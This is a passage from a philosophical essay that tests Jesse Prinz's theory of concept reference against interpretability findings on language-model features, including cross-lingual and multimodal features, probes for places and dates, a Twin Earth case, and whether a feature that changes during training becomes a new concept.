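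Text does differ from a retinal image in that it passes through another mind, which affects covariance. People write "dog" in novels, jokes and lies when there is no dog, and most dogs never appear in anyone's writing. Prinz requires covariance only when other things are equal, which for John means good light and a short distance. For a model, the equivalent condition would have to be something like a writer who recognises the animal and describes it truthfully.

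The word "truthfully" presupposes that the writer's words have content, but so does Prinz's borrowing rule, and he could defend both in the same way. If we allow this, dogs meet the covariance condition. But the string "dog" meets it too, and more reliably (98% against 88% in the example), so we need some other reason to prefer dogs, the more distant cause.

### One feature for several languages

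Dretske's example of a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight or by sound gives a possible reason to think that features covary with kinds and not only with words. A multilingual model might similarly have one feature that is active on "dog", "chien" and "Hund", so no single string would be present every time the feature was active.

Some features work across languages. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To follow the computation, they built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million features. They picked out 27 features that seemed to work in several languages, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts.

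They then replaced the model's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was prompted in. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The intervention was a strong one, since the synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength. Still, it is hard to see how features tied to English strings could have produced the right French and Chinese words.

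Lindsey and colleagues measured how often languages share features by comparing the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. The overlap was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different alphabets. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic described this overlap as "a degree of conceptual universality".

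These results come with two qualifications. English still had a special role, because the shared features for "large" often affected the English output more directly than the French or Chinese output. The prompts are also cases where the method succeeded, and it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

### When sharing appears in training

If a feature responded to one language first and others later, its first cause would probably be a string from that first language. *Crosscoding Through Time* gives some support for this order in BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, many of the features that mattered most for grammar were specific to one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English sentences. The features shared across languages mainly detected punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues also compared the ten most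 important features for each language. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens but was much higher by 341 billion.

But one shared feature complicates this account. It is active on words for "boss" in five languages, including "jefe" in Spanish and "chefe" in Portuguese, and it mattered as much at 6 billion tokens as at 55 billion. The crosscoder gives each feature one firing profile for the whole comparison, so we can't tell whether this feature already responded to all five languages at 6 billion tokens or began with one and added the others later.

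Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, tested more directly whether a model shares representations across languages, by moving activations between translations. In their illustration, a model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The researchers average its activations over these translations and insert the average while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the activations must carry something that doesn't belong to any of the four original languages.

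Körner and colleagues tried this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. From early in training, the model usually produced the inserted word at least as accurately as when it translated it normally. Activations taken from English alone did no better overall, so they concluded that language-specific representations don't form long before shared ones.

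The two studies may not disagree. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its 26 checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart. A phase like the one in BLOOM at 6 billion tokens could have ended before the first checkpoint. Also, the insertion experiment moves whole activations, so it doesn't show that any one feature is shared.

Other studies found that sharing increased at different points in training. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that sharing had begun to rise in the middle layers after only 5,000 steps. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found a sudden increase between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion weights. A BLOOM model half that size never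 showed this increase.

The smaller model's failure does not fit easily with one proposed explanation of sharing. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) proposes that a model with limited capacity has to share representations because it lacks room for a separate set for each language. If capacity were the only factor, we might expect the smaller BLOOM to share more.

Holmström and colleagues also found that sharing between languages can look more complete than it is. In layers where one popular measure showed almost total sharing, a simple classifier could still identify the language with 96% to 99% accuracy. The measure had discarded the part of the activations that held this information. This finding is compatible with Prinz's theory, since a model can encode the language and still use a shared feature, just as John can see which way a monarch butterfly is facing and still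 use the same concept for it.

### A disjunction of strings or a pattern of use

A critic could accept all this evidence and still say that the shared feature is about the words "dog" or "chien" or "Hund" rather than dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same possibility for people, whose concept might mean "some complex function of all the diverse causal intermediaries" between dogs and the concept, instead of "dog".

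Dretske answered that the rat can always learn new signs of a snake, so no finite list of signs is complete. A finished model's weights don't change, but a prompt can introduce a new word. If a user writes "In this story, a zorp is a dog", the dog feature might become active on later uses of "zorp". That would be a reason to reject any fixed list of strings as the feature's content.

A pattern of use is a more serious rival. The words "dog" and "chien" appear in similar surroundings, near words for barking, leashes and vets, and a feature could be about text that fits this pattern. The pattern is present nearly every time the feature is active, and "zorp" fits it as soon as the user defines the word. So the fact that the feature responds to new words rules out a list of strings as its content, but not the pattern.

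The obvious explanation for why English and French have such similar patterns is that dogs bark where each language is spoken. If it is also the best explanation, dogs are the common source of the different strings, just as the rattlesnake is the common source of the sight and the sound.

But "unicorn" and "licorne" also appear in similar contexts, near words for horns, forests and magic, and a model could have one feature for both. Unicorns don't exist, so the similarity comes from stories and pictures that passed from one language to another. A shared feature therefore shows that the strings have some common source, which could be a kind of animal, a tradition of writing about one, or both, as is probably the case for dogs.

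The evidence on how sharing develops doesn't distinguish between these sources, but it shows that details of the text affect sharing. In BLOOM, most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features for punctuation and parentheses. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Hindi's more complex agreement system kept its other features separate.

Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, showed that even the tokeniser affects how early in a model's layers sentences align with their translations. They trained 39 models on one or two languages each and changed only how the text was split. With a tokeniser designed for 419 languages, it took until layer 13 for at least 90% of English and German sentences to be closer to their own translations than to any other sentence. With one designed for only English and German, it took until layer 10. The difference in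 the early and middle layers was visible after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training.

The tokeniser's effect on the model is weaker evidence for the text-based view than it seems. Splitting words differently doesn't change dogs, but the structure of the eye doesn't change them either, and it still affects how people recognise them. The later layers matched translations well with either tokeniser, so the choice of tokeniser mostly changed how soon the model brought the two languages together. It also made almost no difference to how much learning one language helped the model predict the other.

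*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* found no clear link between the amount of translated text in training and the early rise in sharing between languages. This counts against the idea that models connect "dog" with "chien" only because their training text includes translations, which would make the translators the common source. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared features form even when no language dominates the training text, so models don't have to copy patterns from English to other languages.

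*Double Trouble* (2026) provides the best evidence that features covary with patterns of word use. It compares the relative positions of English concepts in models trained on English and different second languages. The second language changed these positions even when the English documents were the same. The differences were present at the first saved checkpoint and lasted through training. Possible causes include differences in what words mean and in which words occur together.

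On the pattern-of-use view, adding French might therefore slightly change what the feature activated by the English word "dog" is about. Prinz would say the feature has the same referent in both models. He already accepts that people can recognise the same kind by different appearances, and in a model, different surrounding words could play the role of those appearances.

### Photographs as well as words

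A photograph can activate a feature without any text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) explains that in a typical vision-language model, a separate network turns the image into lists of numbers, which the language model receives through a connecting layer. If a photograph of a spaniel activates the same feature as the word "dog", the feature has passed something like the test that the child passes by recognising a wombat at the zoo.

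Researchers have begun to find connections of this kind. *SAVERA* (2026) describes earlier work by Pach and colleagues, who changed what the whole model wrote by changing the activity of sparse features in the image network. But *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) allows that one concept may have different directions for images and text. We would then count two features if we identified them by direction, but one if we identified them by what activates them.

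A feature that responds to photographs as well as text is harder to describe as a detector of patterns in text. The critic would have to say that it is about "text that fits the pattern or images of a certain sort", and that description becomes stranger with each kind of input we add. Identifying the feature's content with a distant cause avoids such a list, as it did for concepts that use several senses.

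The evidence is less helpful for a model that learned from text alone. Developers can take a finished language model and train a connecting layer that lets it describe pictures. The layer learns to turn photographs of dogs into activations that make the model write "dog". It could do this equally well if the feature had always been about the word. John needed no such training to apply his concept to the second monarch he saw. The match between photographs and words shows what the combined model can do, but it is weak evidence of what the feature referred to before the developers added pictures.

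### Maps and timelines

Research on places and dates gives another reason to look beyond words. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models thousands of names of places and historical figures. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict a place's latitude and longitude or the year a person died. The probes also worked for names they hadn't been trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence of "grounded representations that reflect the real world" rather than a collection of superficial statistics.

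Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with much simpler representations. He used static word vectors like those of word2vec, which contain nothing except the statistics of text. For names of several words he averaged the vectors. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusing two places with the same name. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains, with 1 as a perfect score:

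| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

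The language models place cities much more precisely, but a high R² doesn't require a detailed map. Knowing only each place's country, and always guessing the middle of that country's places, would score about 0.96. Within countries, even Llama-2 ordered places poorly. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training data, every representation did worse on that continent's places than guessing the average position would.

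He also looked for the words that produce the signal. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further south were closer to "dengue", though none of these words refers to a coordinate.

Karkada and colleagues, whose work on the circle of months also covers maps, show why text statistics can produce one. They assume that how often two places occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between them. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie in a line from west to east, and their table of co-occurrence is:

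| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

One of this table's patterns assigns 1 to A, 0 to B and −1 to C. (For row A, 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × −1 = 0.75, so the table multiplies the pattern by 0.75.) This pattern is the second strongest of the three, after one in which all the towns have the same sign. A word-embedding model that learns the second pattern puts the towns in the right order along a line, and a linear probe can read off their positions. When places are spread over two dimensions, the strongest patterns also vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in a large language model.

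*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) nevertheless concludes that such representations contain "grounded information about the real world". This is compatible with the derivation from co-occurrence. Nearby towns occur together in text partly because they share roads, weather and football leagues, so the statistics carry information about distance. If Lyon had been 300 km further south, people would have written about it differently, and a model trained on their writing would probably have placed it further south.

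The probes are therefore evidence that activations covary with places, but they don't establish that the activations are about places, because text about nearby places covaries with the same activations. Barenholtz recommends testing names whose location differs from what the associated words suggest. A model that correctly placed Paris, Texas, given its name and a sentence about French cafés, would be using more than those words, although it might still be relying on what people had written about the town.

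### Two worlds with the same text

Imagine two worlds in 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of. The liquid people call "water" is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. By coincidence, people in the two worlds have written the same books and letters, word for word. Someone trains a language model on each world's texts, with the same starting weights and the texts in the same order.

Identical text gives identical models, as in the case of the ants who reproduced Wikipedia. Both models have a feature that is active on descriptions of rivers, rain and thirst. The text must be from an early date because modern chemistry books would differ between the worlds, which might lead the models to form different features.

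Both collections have content, unlike the ants' text, but "water" refers to H₂O in one and XYZ in the other. Prinz's covariance condition can't distinguish the two liquids. Either would lead people to write about rain and thirst, so either would reliably activate the feature learned from either collection. The words people use for water also meet the condition.

His first-cause condition can separate the liquids if features borrow their content from words. The Earth model's feature refers to H₂O, because people on Earth used "water" for H₂O when they wrote the text that formed it. The Twin Earth model's feature refers to XYZ. A view that stops at the text says that both features have the same content, and some philosophers would deny that there is any fact about what either refers to. We can compare these views by supposing that the Earth model receives a new letter from Twin Earth about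 the water there:

| View | Earth model's feature | Twin Earth model's feature | Does the Earth model's feature misrepresent the liquid in the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz, with borrowing | H₂O | XYZ | Yes |
| Content stops at the text | Text that uses "water" in a certain way | The same | No |
| No fact of the matter | Nothing determines it | Nothing determines it | No answer |

Prinz's own conditions also suggest that features are only about text, if features can't borrow content. An advantage of this view is that we can find out what a feature is about by studying the model and its inputs. Its disadvantage is that a feature could never misrepresent water, only whether a text used the word "water" in the usual way.

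Knowing whether a feature represents H₂O or XYZ doesn't help us predict any of the model's activations or outputs. This is the best argument for denying that there is a fact of the matter. But knowing which liquid a person is thinking about is equally unhelpful for predicting the brain activity or behavior of two people in 1750 whose brains differ only in which liquid they contain. If we still say that one thinks about H₂O and the other about XYZ, we can't reject the distinction for features just because it makes no difference to how the model works.

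A defender of the no-fact view could instead point out that people drink water and wash in it, while a text-trained model has only read about it. This difference might matter on a theory that ties content to successful action. It matters less on Prinz's theory, which lets a child who has only read about wombats have a concept of them. But covariance can't show that the model borrows content as the child does, because the model's feature covaries with both the word and the liquid.

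We can also keep the world fixed and change the text. Suppose one model is trained only on English and another only on French, and each forms a feature for dogs. The features respond to different strings. Prinz can say that they refer to the same animals, provided that each borrows its content from ordinary words. On the text-based view, their contents differ unless the English and French patterns of use count as the same, and the patterns are unlikely to match exactly. Its defenders would have to decide how similar two patterns must be without appealing to the fact that both are about dogs.

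## Does a feature that changes in training become a new concept?

Suppose a feature responds at first to the letters "man" and later to nouns for people. On Prinz's theory, the text that first produced the feature helps determine what it represents at the end of training only if it is still the same concept. If it has become a new concept, that concept has its own first cause.

### Acquisition, learning and transformation

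In *Furnishing the Mind* (pp. 251–254), Prinz distinguishes acquiring a concept from learning and from transformation. Acquisition forms a new concept and supplies its incipient cause. Learning changes what a concept stores but not what it refers to, as when John finds out that striped caterpillars turn into monarchs and begins to apply his monarch concept to them. In a transformation, the concept's covariance changes so much that a new concept, with its own incipient cause, replaces it.

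Learning changes covariance too, since caterpillars didn't activate John's concept before. Prinz can distinguish learning from transformation by what the concept already referred to. These caterpillars are monarchs, so adding them makes the concept a better detector of the same kind. If monarchs stopped activating the concept and some other animal reliably activated it instead, it would have become a detector of something else. This isn't circular, because Prinz's two conditions settled the concept's reference before the change.

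On this reading, a concept is transformed only if the old kind stops activating it, even if a new kind has started to. Suppose John sees a few faded monarchs and then starts to mistake a kind of pale orange moth for monarchs, so that the moths reliably activate his concept. If that alone gave him a new concept, started by the moths, he would be right about them after all, and people could make any mistaken judgement correct by repeating it often enough.

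### Alligators and crocodiles

Prinz imagines that John forms a concept on seeing an alligator and afterwards, by accident, applies it only to crocodiles. Artiga adds that John might study these animals for years, learn to recognise them at a glance and be an expert on crocodiles by the end of his life. Because he formed the concept on seeing an alligator, Prinz's theory seems to imply that he was wrong every time he applied it to a crocodile.

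Prinz has two replies. One is that John formed a new concept at some point, and that a crocodile was its incipient cause. The other is to concede that John was always wrong. To make this easier to accept, Prinz compares concepts to tools (p. 254). A tool made for swatting flies remains a fly swatter even if people only use it as a paperweight or a can opener.

Artiga rejects both replies. John never decides to form a new concept, and no particular sighting can mark the switch. If the new concept begins with the 56th crocodile, John was wrong about the 55th and right about the 56th, although nothing important happened in between. The fly swatter gets its purpose from its maker's intentions, and Prinz can't explain content by appealing to intentions, because they have content themselves. A tool can also be several things at once, so we can call the fly swatter a paperweight too, whereas on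 Prinz's theory John's concept is about alligators and not crocodiles.

If transformation depends on covariance, the number of sightings doesn't matter, contrary to what the objection about the 56th crocodile assumes. As long as alligators and crocodiles look the same to John, both would activate his concept, however many crocodiles he has seen. The concept hasn't changed, and he makes the same mistake as he did with the viceroy. But an expert can probably tell the two animals apart, for example by the crocodile's narrower snout. Once John's concept includes that difference, alligators no longer activate it, and Prinz can say that John has a concept of crocodiles.

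This change may also be gradual. An alligator might have activated the concept nearly every time at first, half the time during John's studies and hardly ever by the end. Prinz can accept that there is no exact moment of change, just as there is no exact moment when a tadpole becomes a frog. Midway through the change, John's thoughts about a few crocodiles would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. We couldn't date the new concept's first cause exactly either, but it would be a crocodile whichever date we chose, because John saw nothing else.

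On this answer to Artiga, whether John is right about the crocodile in front of him depends, oddly, on how he would respond to an alligator, which he will never see again. Two people could see the same crocodiles and make the same remarks about them, yet have concepts of different animals because only one of them would reject an alligator. Prinz is already committed to something like this, since covariance concerns what would happen in nearby worlds, but it is still a serious drawback of the answer.

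Prinz doesn't need the fly swatter example. A footprint is a fox's if a fox made it, even if every walker thinks it is a dog's. This shows that origins can matter without a designer, but not that they determine what a concept refers to. Prinz could answer the point about several functions by appealing to nominal content, which would include both animals because they look alike.

Artiga also mentions someone whose concept of butterflies began with a butterfly puppet. This case is easier for Prinz because the puppet represents a butterfly, so under the borrowing rule the concept referred to butterflies from the start.

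### What tracking methods hold fixed

To ask the same question about a feature, we have to follow it while its firing profile changes. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), points out that a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. Researchers therefore have to decide what makes two features the same, and their methods differ in what they hold fixed:

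| Method | What stays the same | How a large change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder in *Crosscoding Through Time* | The firing profile | One feature fades and another grows |
| Crosscoder of Ge and colleagues | The ranking of inputs by strength | One feature fades and another grows, unless the change follows the ranking |
| Separate autoencoders, matched by Stecher and colleagues | Most of the firing profile, from one checkpoint to the next | One feature ends and another begins |
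| Linked autoencoders in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* | The feature's number | The same number gets a new description |

The crosscoder in *Crosscoding Through Time* gives each feature a single firing profile, so a feature that is active on "manned" at step 512 is also active on it at step 143,000.

Ge and colleagues allow slightly more variation. A feature's strength, z, is the same for every checkpoint, but the feature counts as active at checkpoint t only if

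z × (decoder norm at t) > threshold

Suppose the threshold is 2 and a feature has a strength of 10 on "man", 8 on "manned", 5 on "woman" and 3 on "students". Multiplying these by a decoder norm of 0.3 gives 3, 2.4, 1.5 and 0.9, so the feature is active only on "man" and "manned". With a norm of 1, it is active on all four. A feature can therefore widen during training, but it can't lose "manned" while gaining "students", because its strength is higher on "manned". The crosscoder in *Learning to Read Out* has the same kind of threshold.

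Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder's training discourages it from merging two different firing profiles, because the merged feature would be active where only one of the two belonged, making the reconstruction of the activations less accurate. This is reassuring if the profiles belong to unrelated features. But if a single feature changed its profile, the same pressure would favor describing it as two.

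With the matching method, Stecher and colleagues also record the end of one feature and the start of another when a feature's profile changes so sharply that the correlation falls below 0.5. They do count features that broaden or narrow between matched checkpoints. However, they measure a feature's breadth by how many other features' activity it contains, so a feature can seem to broaden because narrower ones have formed around it.

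*Crosscoding Through Time* summarizes its results for Pythia as "features evolve from token-specific detectors to group-level abstract concepts". Given the method, this can only describe which features matter at each stage, not how any one feature changes. The results list the feature for the string "man" separately from the one for plural nouns for people. The "man" feature still has nearly half of its total effect at the end of training, so it evidently didn't turn into the other one. Similarly, in the test by Ge and colleagues with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features connected with the phrase after the noun each had the largest effect in turn.

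A feature may also seem to fade when it hasn't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. The penalty on active features can shrink a feature's decoder norm to zero in one model even when the feature is weakly present there. The crosscoder can also represent the same information with different features in each model. In one crosscoder, 265 features appeared to belong only to the chat model, but 17.7% of them scored within the range covering the middle 95% of shared features. The crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* use the same type of penalty, so some features that seem specific to one checkpoint may have lasted longer.

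Alternatively, the feature may have moved to another layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features across the layers of image models during training. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a deeper one. If language models behave similarly, a feature that moved could seem to have disappeared when the crosscoder covers only a middle layer.

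### Can a single feature change?

Some methods do allow a feature to change what it responds to. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, a feature keeps its number even when it starts responding to something else, as the "firm" feature did when it shifted towards companies. Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed only from the checkpoint where it takes on the meaning it keeps until the end of training. In Prinz's terms, this treats every lasting shift as the start of a new concept.

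*Sparse CLIP* (2026) gives an example from a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. The sparse features are part of this model, so the example doesn't depend on a separate autoencoder. After 1% of training, one feature was active on red fruits and various creatures. It later narrowed to rose hips. It finally became a detector for dog roses, the wild roses that produce such hips, while remaining active on the hips.

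If the feature is one concept throughout training, its first causes were pictures and words for a mixed group of things. Most of those things no longer activate it, so Prinz could say that the feature was transformed and now refers to dog roses.

But a feature's place in a network may be a poor guide to whether it is the same concept. What the network represents in one place could change completely, and the same content can also move to different neurons. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that the neurons that respond most to a piece of programming grammar, such as the keyword "for", keep changing after the model's behaviour has settled. Neuroscientists have found something similar in animals, whose neurons can reorganise over days or weeks while the information they carry stays readable.

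### A feature that begins with "man"

We can now work through the feature from the start of this section. It is hypothetical. Suppose we run the same 20,000 tokens of text through three checkpoints and count the places where the feature is active:

| Text | Places in the sample | Active at step 512 | Active at step 1,000 | Active at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "man" | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
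| "man" at the start of other words, such as "manned" | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| "woman", "boy" and similar nouns | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Other nouns for people, such as "students" | 156 | 0 | 0 | 156 |
| **Total** | **260** | **40** | **100** | **250** |

A crosscoder would need at least two features to describe this history, because "manned" drops out while "students" comes in. The result of matching separate autoencoders depends on which checkpoints we use. If we ignore how strongly the feature is active, the correlation between two firing profiles is

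r = (s − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the shares of the sample on which the feature is active at each checkpoint, and s is the share on which it is active at both. Between steps 512 and 1,000, p is 0.002, q is 0.005 and s is 0.0018, so the correlation r is 0.57. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, r is 0.59. Both values are above the threshold of 0.5, so we would count one feature that lasted. Without the checkpoint at step 1,000, we would compare steps 512 and 2,000 directly. The correlation would be 0.30, and we would conclude that one feature ended and another began.

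This is the matching method's version of the 55th and 56th crocodiles. Xu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a model's activations at any place in the text change by no more than a small amount in one training step:

‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG

Here η is the step size, G is an upper limit on the gradient, and L is a limit on how sharply the activations respond to the weights. With a checkpoint at every step, neighbouring profiles would therefore usually be very similar, and a chain of matches between neighbours could begin and end with features that had nothing in common. The lasting features that Stecher and colleagues studied don't seem to have drifted like this, since their profiles at step 1,000 were already close to the final ones.

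What is the hypothetical feature about at step 2,000? Prinz's answer depends on whether it is still the concept that formed by step 512:

| | Same concept | Transformed concept |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | Early occurrences of the string "man" | Later occurrences of nouns for people |
| Content if features can't borrow | The string "man" | Nouns for people |
| Content if features can borrow | Still the string "man" | People |
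| Is it right to be active on "students"? | No | Yes |

Borrowing makes no difference in the first case, because a string that also occurs in "manned" has no single content to borrow. The later nouns all refer to people, so a transformed feature could borrow that content from them. The exact starting date of the new concept needn't matter, as with John's crocodiles. Training covers about 1.5 million texts between steps 512 and 2,000, but the nouns the feature came to respond to refer to people whichever of those texts we count.

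This feature was transformed, by the test of whether the old kind has dropped out. The string "man" is no longer enough to activate it, since "manned" contains that string and doesn't activate it. If "manned" had continued to activate it, the feature would be like John before he learned to tell the animals apart. It would still be about the string "man", and it would be wrong at 220 of the 260 places where it was active.

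That second result is hard to believe. The feature would respond to every noun for a person in the sample, plus ten other words, and most researchers would call it a feature for people that makes a few errors. Artiga's objection seems stronger here than in the alligator case, because we have no prior conviction that a feature must keep its original content. Prinz could reply that a large enough gain in covariance also transforms a concept. But he would then need to say how large, and the frequent mistake about the moth might again stop counting as a mistake.

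### What would decide between one concept and two?

Researchers would first need to find out whether one feature changed or a second one replaced it. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so they would have to repeat that part of training and save the model more often. If both features existed at the same time, one active on "manned" but not "students" and the other on "students" but not "manned", that would point to replacement. If each checkpoint had only one feature, with an activation pattern between those two, a gradual change would be more likely.

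The method of Järve and colleagues could help, because it compares every checkpoint with one fixed reference checkpoint, so small changes can't add up unnoticed. It gives each feature two scores. The first comes from applying the reference checkpoint's autoencoder to the checkpoint being compared, and the second from finding the most similar feature in an autoencoder trained separately on that checkpoint. A low first score may only mean that the feature's direction has changed, and a low second score may mean that the second autoencoder missed the feature, so Järve and colleagues keep the higher score. For the "man" feature, researchers would also need to retrain the separate autoencoders with different starting values, since a single run might split a feature in two or miss it.

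If a single feature did change, its old inputs might still activate it. The strongest examples can't show whether they do, because at step 2,000 those examples might all be nouns for people even if "manned" still activated the feature weakly. The same is true of the "firm" feature and "a firm mattress". To find out, researchers would have to measure the feature's activity, however weak, on every occurrence of the original string.

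An experiment could also test whether the later feature depended on the earlier one. Researchers could suppress the "man" feature from step 512 onwards, continue training on the same text and see when a feature for people appeared. A long delay would suggest that the model built the later feature out of the earlier one. It wouldn't prove that they were one concept, because one concept may help to form another without becoming it, as John's concept of wings may have helped him to form his concept of monarchs. If the feature for people appeared as early as it does without the suppression, and with the same firing profile, the early responses to "man" probably contributed little to its origin, and Prinz would have to look for its first cause in other text.
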